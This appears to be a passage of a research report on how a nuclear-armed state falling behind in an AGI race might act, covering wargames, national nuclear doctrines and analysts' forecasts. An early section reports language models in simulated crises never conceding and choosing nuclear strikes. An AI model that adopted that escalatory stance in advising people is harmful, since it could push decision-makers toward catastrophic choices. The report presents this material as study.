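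GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It typically ended up threatening the enemy's cities, used at least a tactical nuclear weapon in every game and won 75% of the time. In games without a deadline, it usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other two models. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched multiple tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had made so many threats without carrying them out.

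All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in deadline games. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, and the game's accident rule, which sometimes pushed nuclear moves a few steps higher, raised it to all-out war. Those two games illustrate the danger of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state escalates knowing that events may slip out of its control.

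The scenario closest to an AGI race was a contest over rare minerals that would settle technological leadership for a generation, with a 15-turn limit and a single winner. In one such game, Gemini threatened the kind of gamble that people fear from a laggard. It threatened a full nuclear launch against the other side's population, refused to accept "a future of obsolescence" and declared that "we either win together or perish together".

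### Why the models' choices say little about governments

The models were partly repeating their prompts. In the games about shifting power, the declining state's prompt included a warning that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world. Claude, playing that state, wrote that accepting its rival's gains would trigger "cascade effects globally". All three all-out wars occurred in the two scenarios with the most alarming prompts. According to one prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. According to the other, defeat meant the end of the regime and "all options must be considered".

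That also makes the effect of the deadline harder to isolate, as Payne concedes, because the deadline games had different stories from the open-ended ones. The mineral contest and a standoff over disputed territory are the better comparison, since their prompts did not predict the state's destruction. GPT-5.2 still escalated further in both than it usually did without a deadline, so time pressure probably explains part of the change.

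The scoring was a bigger problem because a player could start a nuclear war and win, whereas nuclear war was worth −20 in the brinkmanship examples. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not count in the victory conditions, and mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn.

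Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest move the models made, returning to pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices. By contrast, most of the declining great powers that MacDonald and Parent studied cut back their commitments. The models are therefore poor stand-ins for governments in decline, some of which have given up empires.

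The results also depended more on which model was playing than on the situation. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 did not go beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16. Payne takes this variety as a sign that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. It is also a reason not to assume that states would behave like any one model. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated small nuclear weapons as usable.

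A New York Post headline about the study called AI models more willing to start a nuclear war than people, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) defends the headline as accurate. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but no people played, so the study cannot support the comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, provides better evidence. It gave 107 national security experts and a group of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

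If governments start asking such models for advice in a crisis, one that never recommends conceding would be a dangerous adviser to a state in decline.

### Who played and what they could lose

| Study | Players | What they could lose | Behaviour of the losing or threatened side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | Students and university staff | Nothing, since the sums were imaginary | 92% gambled |
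| Tingley | Paid volunteers | Some of their earnings | More waste when the future mattered more |
| Sagan and Valentino | American public | Nothing | 56% chose a nuclear strike over losing 20,000 soldiers |
| Pauly | American officials and officers | Colleagues' good opinion | Mostly refused to use nuclear weapons |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Mostly AI specialists and trainees | The game | Attacked in "quite a few" games, with nuclear weapons in a few |
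| Payne | Language models | The game | Never conceded, and escalated most when time was short |

The people with the most experience of government were the most reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and the language models were the least reluctant. That ordering is encouraging, but the scenarios differed so much that it may be a coincidence. The survey's adversary was Iran, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the officials in Pauly's games usually faced the nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

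The studies agree more about the effect of deadlines. Runners-up in Intelligence Rising attacked near the end, GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when it had a final turn, and Japan's leaders set their dates for war once they knew when the oil would run out. But a game's last turn gives players a much stronger incentive than a real state would face, because a government that used nuclear weapons just before its rival deployed AGI would still have to govern afterwards, if it survived.

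A more useful experiment would put experienced officials in charge of the state that is falling behind and give half of them a date on which their arsenal would stop working. The other half would face the same decline with an arsenal they trusted. Both groups would need to be able to concede and keep playing, because a game that ends with any concession is a poor test of whether they would accept decline or gamble.

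## What nuclear-armed states say would threaten their existence

Nuclear-armed governments publish doctrines, laws and speeches about when they might use nuclear weapons. This declaratory policy is the closest thing to an official account of a state's existential threshold. But governments write these texts for their rivals to read, so the stated threshold may be well below the real one. Some governments prefer not to state a threshold.

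### Russia's "critical threat"

Russia's doctrine is unusually specific. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which President Putin approved on 19 November, reserves Russia's right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

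A state can lose a province and still exist, so the new wording covers more kinds of defeat. It is also imprecise. The president decides when a threat is critical, and Savenko (2026), in *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия*, points out that the decree gives no numerical scale for this, such as a number of incidents or an amount of damage.

The doctrine lists four other conditions for nuclear use. Three are attacks already under way: ballistic missiles heading for Russia or an ally, an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that crosses the Russian border. The fourth is enemy action against critical infrastructure, if disabling it would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The text does not specify a weapon, so a cyberattack could meet this condition, as could a bombing.

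Russia separately lists military risks that it hopes to neutralise through deterrence, including a rival's missile defences and armed drones, and any attempt to cut off part of Russian territory. On this reading, Russia would have grounds for nuclear use if a rival sent a million drones across its border, while building them would count as a risk.

Russian officials have made inconsistent statements since then. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Western deliveries of nuclear weapons to Kyiv, open or secret, could force Russia to use its own against Ukraine (Lenta.ru, *Оглашено условие нанесения ядерного удара России по Украине*, 2026). The doctrine lists placing nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear country only as a risk.

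Putin, who would make the decision, has sounded more cautious. On 1 October he said the world must ensure that nobody ever uses weapons of mass destruction (Reuters, in The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026). In November he, Trump and Xi reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

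*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, interprets the 2024 revision as an attempt to frighten NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine and as a reflection of Russia's weakened conventional forces. If this interpretation is right, Russia compensated for weakness by widening its nuclear threats, which is easy to do. A state losing ground to an AGI leader could do the same long before it was ready to carry out the threats.

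### Broad triggers in North Korea and Pakistan

North Korea's list is much broader. In September 2022 its parliament passed a law that names five cases for nuclear use:

- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction
- any attack on the leadership or the nuclear command
- a deadly attack on important strategic sites
- a need to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to seize the initiative in it
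- any other "catastrophic crisis" for the existence of the state and the safety of its people

In the first three cases, North Korea's leaders need only judge that an attack is near to use nuclear weapons. The 2013 law was narrower, dealing with invasion or attack by a nuclear-armed state, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* concludes that the new cases cover almost every nuclear, non-nuclear or political crisis imaginable. DW reported that North Korea also wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023.

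North Korea threatens nuclear use over nearly everything, so its enemies can learn little from its threats about which loss it would consider fatal. A more informative clause in its nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. North Korea evidently fears that an enemy could kill its leader before he gave an order.

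Pakistan has not published a full doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds is *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002), by two Italian physicists who met Khalid Kidwai in Islamabad. Kidwai told them that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only "if the very existence of Pakistan as a state is at stake". He said this would be so if India conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or destabilised the country politically and stirred up large-scale subversion.

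The last two need not involve a battle, which makes this the clearest case of a nuclear-armed state naming non-military losses as triggers. In 1999 Pakistani officials had described the threshold only as a major military defeat or a threat to occupy vital cities, economic centres or communication nodes. The physicists' notes give a naval blockade and the stopping of the Indus river as examples of economic strangling, and both would be deliberate acts by India. The report does not suggest that Pakistan would treat being outcompeted as a trigger.

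Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini asked Kidwai whether the conditions were too broad and too vague. He answered that there was no danger of nuclear war if both governments decided rationally, because India would stay well away from the thresholds. The vagueness is therefore meant to keep India away from all of them. The two physicists found this "far from reassuring" and compared it to a local doomsday machine.

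India came close to Pakistan's economic threshold in April 2025, when it suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus basin after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Pakistan's government replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. But India did not have the reservoirs to hold back much of the flow and would need years to build them. If India then diverted a little more water each year, Pakistan would have to decide when the loss amounted to economic strangling.

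### China's pledge and the doubts about it

China pledged on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or in any circumstances. It repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to losing an AGI race, or even to a conventional invasion.

Some Chinese officers have argued for exceptions to China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2005 General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired conventional missiles at targets in China. The foreign ministry called this his personal view. A 2004 textbook for China's missile force discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional strikes on nuclear sites, large dams or major cities. Fiona Cunningham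 and Taylor Fravel, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), concluded that China was unlikely to give up the pledge but was allowing some ambiguity about how it would apply.

The Pentagon does not fully believe China's no-first-use pledge. In its 2023 report on Chinese military power, it judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command. It also judged that China would probably consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. These are American inferences, and military planners have reason to assume the worst. But if they are right, the party's survival matters more to Beijing than where the fighting takes place, and China could see defeat over Taiwan as a threat to its existence.

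### French and American ambiguity

French presidents say that nuclear weapons protect France's vital interests but deliberately leave those interests undefined. Jacques Chirac came closest to naming an economic one in a 2006 speech, when he said that France should protect its strategic supplies and that the president would judge whether an attack on them was serious enough to touch its vital interests. In 2020 Emmanuel Macron said that France's vital interests had a European dimension, and that France might give an aggressor a single nuclear warning to restore deterrence. Such a warning would resemble the brinkmanship that Schelling described.

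Macron also showed why presidents avoid being specific. In October 2022 he said on television that a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine would not involve France's fundamental interests. Critics complained that he had told Moscow what it could do without fear of a French nuclear response.

American policy is more restrictive on paper. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own or its allies' vital interests. It left a "narrow range" of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, and it rejected a no-first-use pledge because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could have such effects.

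In a passage quoted by NTI, an American non-profit, the 2018 review gave as examples attacks on civilians or infrastructure and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The 2022 text does not repeat these examples, but it does not exclude any of them.

The Trump administration is conducting a less formal strategy review instead of a new posture review. In August 2026 senior Pentagon officials confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). But they want more options for limited nuclear strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said he wanted a strategy tied to American interests that are in specific cases "non-existential", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

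Colby's remark suggests that a government may plan for limited nuclear use in a regional war even if losing would not threaten its existence. The 2022 American review similarly warned that Moscow might use shorter-range nuclear weapons to win a war on its borders or to avoid losing one.

### Which losses from AGI the texts cover

The table compares five losses that a laggard might suffer with these texts. It leaves out France, where the president would decide every case.

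| Loss | Russia | North Korea | Pakistan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional defeat at home | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No, on paper |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | Yes | Yes | Not named | Possibly | No, on paper |
| Economic displacement | No | Only as a "catastrophic crisis" | Only as strangling | No | No |
| Subversion of the regime | No | Only as a "catastrophic crisis" | Yes | No | No |
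| Growing doubt about the arsenal | A risk, not a trigger | No | No | No | No |

The states' declarations most clearly cover a conventional defeat on home soil, but most of the defeats in the opening scenario would happen elsewhere. Under the Russian text, losing a war in a third country or an ally other than Belarus would not count. A disputed island is harder to classify, because a state that claims it can call its loss a threat to territorial integrity.

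A cyberattack on nuclear command fits the published Russian and North Korean conditions for nuclear use well, but an AGI leader might come close to such an attack without intending to. Suppose its AI systems enter a military network to read messages, and the network also carries launch orders. The lagging state's engineers find the intrusion but cannot tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. The leader could then appear to have met one of those conditions, even though it only wanted information.

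Economic displacement fits these stated threats much less well. If the leader's AI-run companies take over the lagging state's export markets, there has been no attack. The lagging state might call a ban on AI chips a form of strangling, but the ban would work far more slowly than a blockade.

Only Pakistan explicitly names subversion as a trigger for nuclear use, and subversion is hard to prove. Authoritarian governments often blame foreigners for protests at home, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether an accusation was sincere. Even if it was, the doctrine of any state other than Pakistan that had fallen behind would not have warned the leader that subversion could trigger nuclear use.

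The largest gap in these statements is that no government says what it would do if it expected to lose its ability to retaliate. The earlier models suggested that a state in that position has the strongest reason to act early. Russia lists missile defence as a risk, and the other texts do not cover the problem at all. The reason for silence is obvious, since a government that announced it would strike when its arsenal became vulnerable would be admitting the weakness and inviting its rival to strike first.

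American policy might now ease this doubt a little. The Pentagon has long required its forces to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched, a mission called damage limitation. In *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the Arms Control Association argues that this mission makes war more likely because it gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. NBC News reported in August 2026 that the strategy review would give damage limitation less weight. Colby came close to accepting that the United States and China cannot disarm each other, saying that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". A Chinese planner would probably note that the next administration could reverse the policy, and that AGI could restore the capability.

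### Why gradual loss supplies no trigger

Nearly all the triggers in these texts are acts an adversary commits on a particular day, such as launching missiles, crossing a border or closing a port, whereas gradual decline has no single triggering event. Even where a text describes a condition, such as Russia's "critical threat", the condition counts only if an attack caused it. The texts therefore give little guidance to a state whose adversary weakens it through a series of small steps.

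However, a laggard can rewrite its doctrine as it declines. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan all described broader triggers for nuclear use in later statements than in earlier ones. A laggard could declare that an attack on its power grid or AI data centres would meet its conditions for nuclear use, or that it would treat any foreign effort to destabilise its government as aggression. If the leader had been doing these things for years, it would already have crossed the new red line, and the laggard would have to enforce the line at once or it would lose credibility.

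### What governments say about being behind in AI

American officials have openly said they want a large lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Given Fearon's model, these statements would give a rival little reason to expect generous terms later.

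China has admitted to being behind. Its 2017 plan for AI acknowledged a gap with the developed countries and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generational gap in military technology. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. All three sound like a government that expects to catch up, and in the models that expectation is a strong reason to wait.

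In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". In March 2018, in the speech in which he presented Russia's new nuclear weapons, he said that falling behind was the main threat to the country and that technological dependence ends in the loss of sovereignty. In 2024 Russia added critical threats to its sovereignty to its grounds for nuclear use, but only if they come from a conventional attack. Putin has not said that falling behind in AI could justify nuclear use, but he has already made most of the argument a Russian government would need to say so.

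After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should stay "always under human control", Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

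US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The topics announced so far concern accidents and loss of control. Talks on these topics would help if a malfunctioning AI agent looked like an attack, but they do not address what the state leading in AGI would promise a rival that had lost the race.

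### How far doctrine predicts behaviour

Ukraine has tested Russia's nuclear thresholds more than any other country. Its troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. In June 2025, after Russia had widened its stated conditions for nuclear use, Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at several air bases that house part of Russia's nuclear force. On some nights hundreds of drones have crossed the border. Each of these events arguably met one of the published conditions, but Russia responded with conventional weapons. Savenko quotes Putin as saying in May 2025 that there had been no need to use nuclear weapons and that he hoped there would be none.

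Russia could still fight back without nuclear weapons, as Pakistan could in 2025, so its nuclear restraint is weaker evidence than it first seems of how a state falling behind an AGI leader would act.

A published doctrine can also restrain the government that wrote it. Podvig (2026) recalls in *The limits of nuclear threats* that Russia's nuclear rhetoric at the start of the 2022 invasion met almost universal condemnation. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began pointing to the conditions in their doctrine. Those narrow conditions gave foreign governments a standard to hold Russia to, which the vaguer 2024 wording weakened.

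South Asian officials have learned to discount nuclear talk. In *Escalation dynamics under the nuclear shadow*, former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood describes much of the signalling between India and Pakistan as "rhetorical noise" meant to make the risk look greater. A Pakistani essay in Dawn argues that India's strategy is to exploit gaps in Pakistan's thresholds and test where they really are. Such testing is dangerous because India can find a real threshold only by crossing it.

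Doctrine can also understate the danger. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, yet East German archives opened after the Cold War contained Warsaw Pact plans that assumed early nuclear strikes. China's pledge is older and more credible, since for decades China kept its arsenal small and off alert. But China made that pledge while it was catching up, and has never had to keep it while falling irreversibly behind.

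These texts are most useful for identifying what an AGI leader should avoid, above all interfering with a laggard's nuclear command or trying to kill its leaders. They are a poor guide to how much else the AGI leader could take. The American review of 2022 warned of this problem, the risk of "unknowingly" crossing "a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold". It proposed better intelligence, war games and dialogue with rivals to reduce that risk, but noted that the United States had made little progress on dialogue with China.

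## What analysts of an AGI race expect a laggard to do

No doctrine covers what a government would do if it lost an AGI race, but since the end of 2024 a small group of analysts has addressed that question directly. Most have China in mind as the laggard. They use much the same models and historical cases, yet some expect a laggard to sabotage the leader's AI programme almost automatically, while others think an attack is unlikely.

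### Sabotage as the expected response

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Data centres and power plants are expensive, exposed and slow to replace, so attacking them is easier than defending them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang welcome the threat because it would push governments to develop AI more slowly and on terms their rivals could accept.

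In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he sees a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage keeps the United States from building superintelligence alone.

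The same odds imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of these outcomes might be fairly harmless, with American companies carrying on in underground data centres. In the rest, two nuclear-armed states would be attacking targets on each other's territory.

Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if either the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. These are very different losses for a state with a working nuclear arsenal. Britain and France stopped being first-rank great powers but kept their territory and their governments. The 70% figure would probably be much lower if it covered only the fall of the regime, and so would the chance of a desperate response.

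Delaney lists the forms an attack could take, from the most likely to the least:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure with small weapons
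- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the United States

He expects China to start at the top of the list and work down, which would leave time to negotiate.

Critics doubt that a laggard could do enough damage to a rival's AI program to matter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) raised this problem, and Michael Mazarr returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either government would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and he sees no obvious point at which it should start one.

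If Mazarr is right, a laggard has no option between cyberattacks, which are possible but may achieve little, and nuclear attacks, which would achieve a lot but invite destruction. If its cyberattacks failed, the government would have to choose between giving up and taking a far larger step than it had planned.

Delaney is more optimistic about modest measures, because computing power is still concentrated in a few places and defending it would take the leader time and money. A laggard could also plant malicious code in the leader's training runs, or just claim to have done so, and the leader might not dare to rely on its own models militarily. This would be an inexpensive way to blunt a sub-nuclear advantage.

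The lack of a clear threshold helps the leader. The leader could add data centres and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, as in Schelling's salami tactics, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague red lines can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably send more if it were sure that none would be shot down.

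Delaney also thought that missile strikes on a rival's commercial AI projects lay far outside accepted behaviour. In March 2026, however, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that governments now regard data centres as military targets. What China would risk remains unclear, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and did not strike American soil.

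### The case that a race invites war

In late 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat itself. Racing makes sense if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and if states act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that expects the same advantage has a strong reason to stop the leader by force. The race is therefore likely to lead to a great-power war if the assumptions are true, and there is much less reason to race if they are false.

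But a government that puts survival first would also want to avoid nuclear war, and Katzke and Futerman's assumptions do not establish which danger it would fear more. Fearon argues that if the laggard's arsenal survives, the contest still depends on which side will accept more risk. This also undercuts Katzke and Futerman's first assumption, because a leader that can still lose its cities does not have a decisive advantage.

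### RAND's low estimate

Burdette and Demelash (2025), both researchers at RAND, reach the least alarming conclusion of the group in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask when a state would use force to stop a rival from getting AGI or from catching up. Their answer depends on four variables: what shift in power the state expects, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger, which is the commitment problem again.

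For a laggard behind an AGI leader, these variables conflict. The expected shift in power would be very large, which favours attack. But it is doubtful that an attack would prevent the shift, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could destroy the laggard. Whether conflict seems inevitable would depend a good deal on what the leader said and did.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They kept both conclusions in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

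The danger would plausibly be greater from the side that already has AGI. It would have better cyber weapons and better defences against retaliation, and the laggard's unfinished project would be a more fragile target. The leader would also have seen what AGI could do, which a laggard trying to prevent a monopoly could only forecast.

American analysts have begun to discuss such strikes openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres involved before China has AGI. Many people criticised the idea as reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a public register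 of AI incidents and hazards.

A laggard might not simply wait and catch up, because the leader would have more reason to attack as the gap narrowed. A laggard that feared an attack would hide its progress, so the leader would have to guess how close it was and might guess wrong.

Burdette and Demelash specify what would change their minds. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that the first state to build it will keep its lead. If leaders also thought they could use force without setting off a general war, "they might roll the iron dice". Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, points out in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that, on this account, explaining the power of AGI to politicians also makes them readier to attack, even though it seems like a plain good.

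### Risking war without choosing it

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between these views. They give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Superintelligence exists only in theory, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough. Both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something as apparently harmless as software research.

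But a government that would not choose war might still accept a risk of it. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. They think a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves in a rapid feedback loop, which they call an intelligence explosion.

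In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union was a closer match for a laggard than the United States was. Khrushchev took a risk to repair a weakness and, by most accounts, misjudged how dangerous it was. The United States, which forced the crisis, was much the stronger state and was demanding the removal of missiles that its spy planes had photographed. A laggard would be demanding that a stronger state switch off something invisible, and it would have a hard time checking whether the leader had complied.

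Most of the danger that Rendall and colleagues describe comes from misjudgement of that kind. Because AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, each side may reach its own view of who is ahead. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its networks. They add that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and Goldstein and Salib expect this too.

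*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes threats to launchers and submarines much like those Aschenbrenner predicts. A government worried about these threats would have to take ambiguous warning signs more seriously and keep its forces closer to launch, even if the leader was not planning an attack.

China does not currently behave like a state losing a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current types of language model will lead to superintelligence. This makes a gamble unlikely for now, but it could also mean that Chinese leaders change their minds late and suddenly, with little time to consider mild responses.

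### Taiwan as the place for a gamble

Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

By disabling Taiwan's chip plants, a laggard could hurt the leader's AI programme without touching the leader's homeland. Suppose the leader's computing power would otherwise double every year, and 90% of its new chips came from Taiwan. If the plants stopped, then after two years the leader would have about a third of the computing power it had expected. It would still have more than it started with, because its existing chips would keep working and the other 10% of new chips would still arrive. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why losing Taiwan slowed the Western companies in the Intelligence Rising games without deciding the race.

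Timing could also push China to act. China's forces are strongest close to its own coast, but an AGI leader's improving drones and submarines would erode that advantage every year. The leader would also be building chip plants at home, so stopping production in Taiwan would hurt it less. A government that had always meant to take the island might conclude that its best chance was about to pass. Japan's planners reasoned this way about the American fleet.

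A war over Taiwan would also be one of the hardest to keep limited. China has long cared more about the island than the United States has, but the chip plants there give the United States more reason to fight. Neither government could then be sure which side was more resolute, and Powell expects brinkmanship in those conditions. Delaney adds that once the two were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres inside the United States would seem less outlandish. So an invasion meant to be local could lead to strikes that a laggard would hesitate to launch in peacetime.

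If the Pentagon is right that China might consider using nuclear weapons after a defeat over Taiwan, fighting over Taiwan to escape decline could bring China to the point where it sees its survival at stake sooner than decline would.

### Where the analysts part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four assumptions about the race, none of which anyone can yet test.

| | The laggard has more reason to attack if | It has more reason to wait if |
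|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI improves itself and the gap grows within months | Companies and armies take years to absorb AGI |
| Visibility | It can see the leader pulling away | It cannot tell, or does not believe it |
| Permanence | The first state with AGI can keep others out | It can copy or steal its way back |
| Sabotage | An attack would cost the leader a lot of time | The leader could rebuild quickly or hide its work |

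Delaney points out that if AI takes off too fast, China may notice too late, and if it takes off slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. The dangerous range is in between, where the takeoff lasts months or a few years. The analysts who expect sabotage mostly assume a takeoff of that length.

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when governments know little about each other's progress, and she prefers a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. He also warns that a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government close to a decisive lead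 would have little reason to be open.

The record so far suggests that falling behind may not be permanent, which favours waiting. Delaney expects China to bet that it can follow quickly, letting American companies pay for discoveries and then copying or stealing them. For three years, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. He notes that China might fall behind even with the same models, because it has less computing power to run them on. The November 2026 attempt to cut off smuggled chips, rented computing power and copied outputs tests how much China's position depends on them.

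How much a laggard gains from sabotage depends on how far behind it is. Delaney counts an attack as a success if it delays the leader by six months. That delay would close three-quarters of the gap for a laggard that trails by eight months, as CAISI estimated for China in 2026, but only a sixth for one that trails by three years. A laggard therefore gains more from sabotage when it still has a good chance of catching up without it than when it is desperate. This calculation holds only if the leader does not sabotage the laggard in return.

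### Promises from a state that no longer needs to keep them

If much of the danger comes from what a laggard expects, the leader might reduce it by changing those expectations. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and they examine how the United States could show that it would not do this. They defend this policy, which they call restraint, as in America's own interest, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

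Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a leader's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, when penalties that seem large now might seem trivial. The second, the type-shift problem, is that presidents and officials change, and so do their aims, so a rival that trusts the current government must still worry about the next one.

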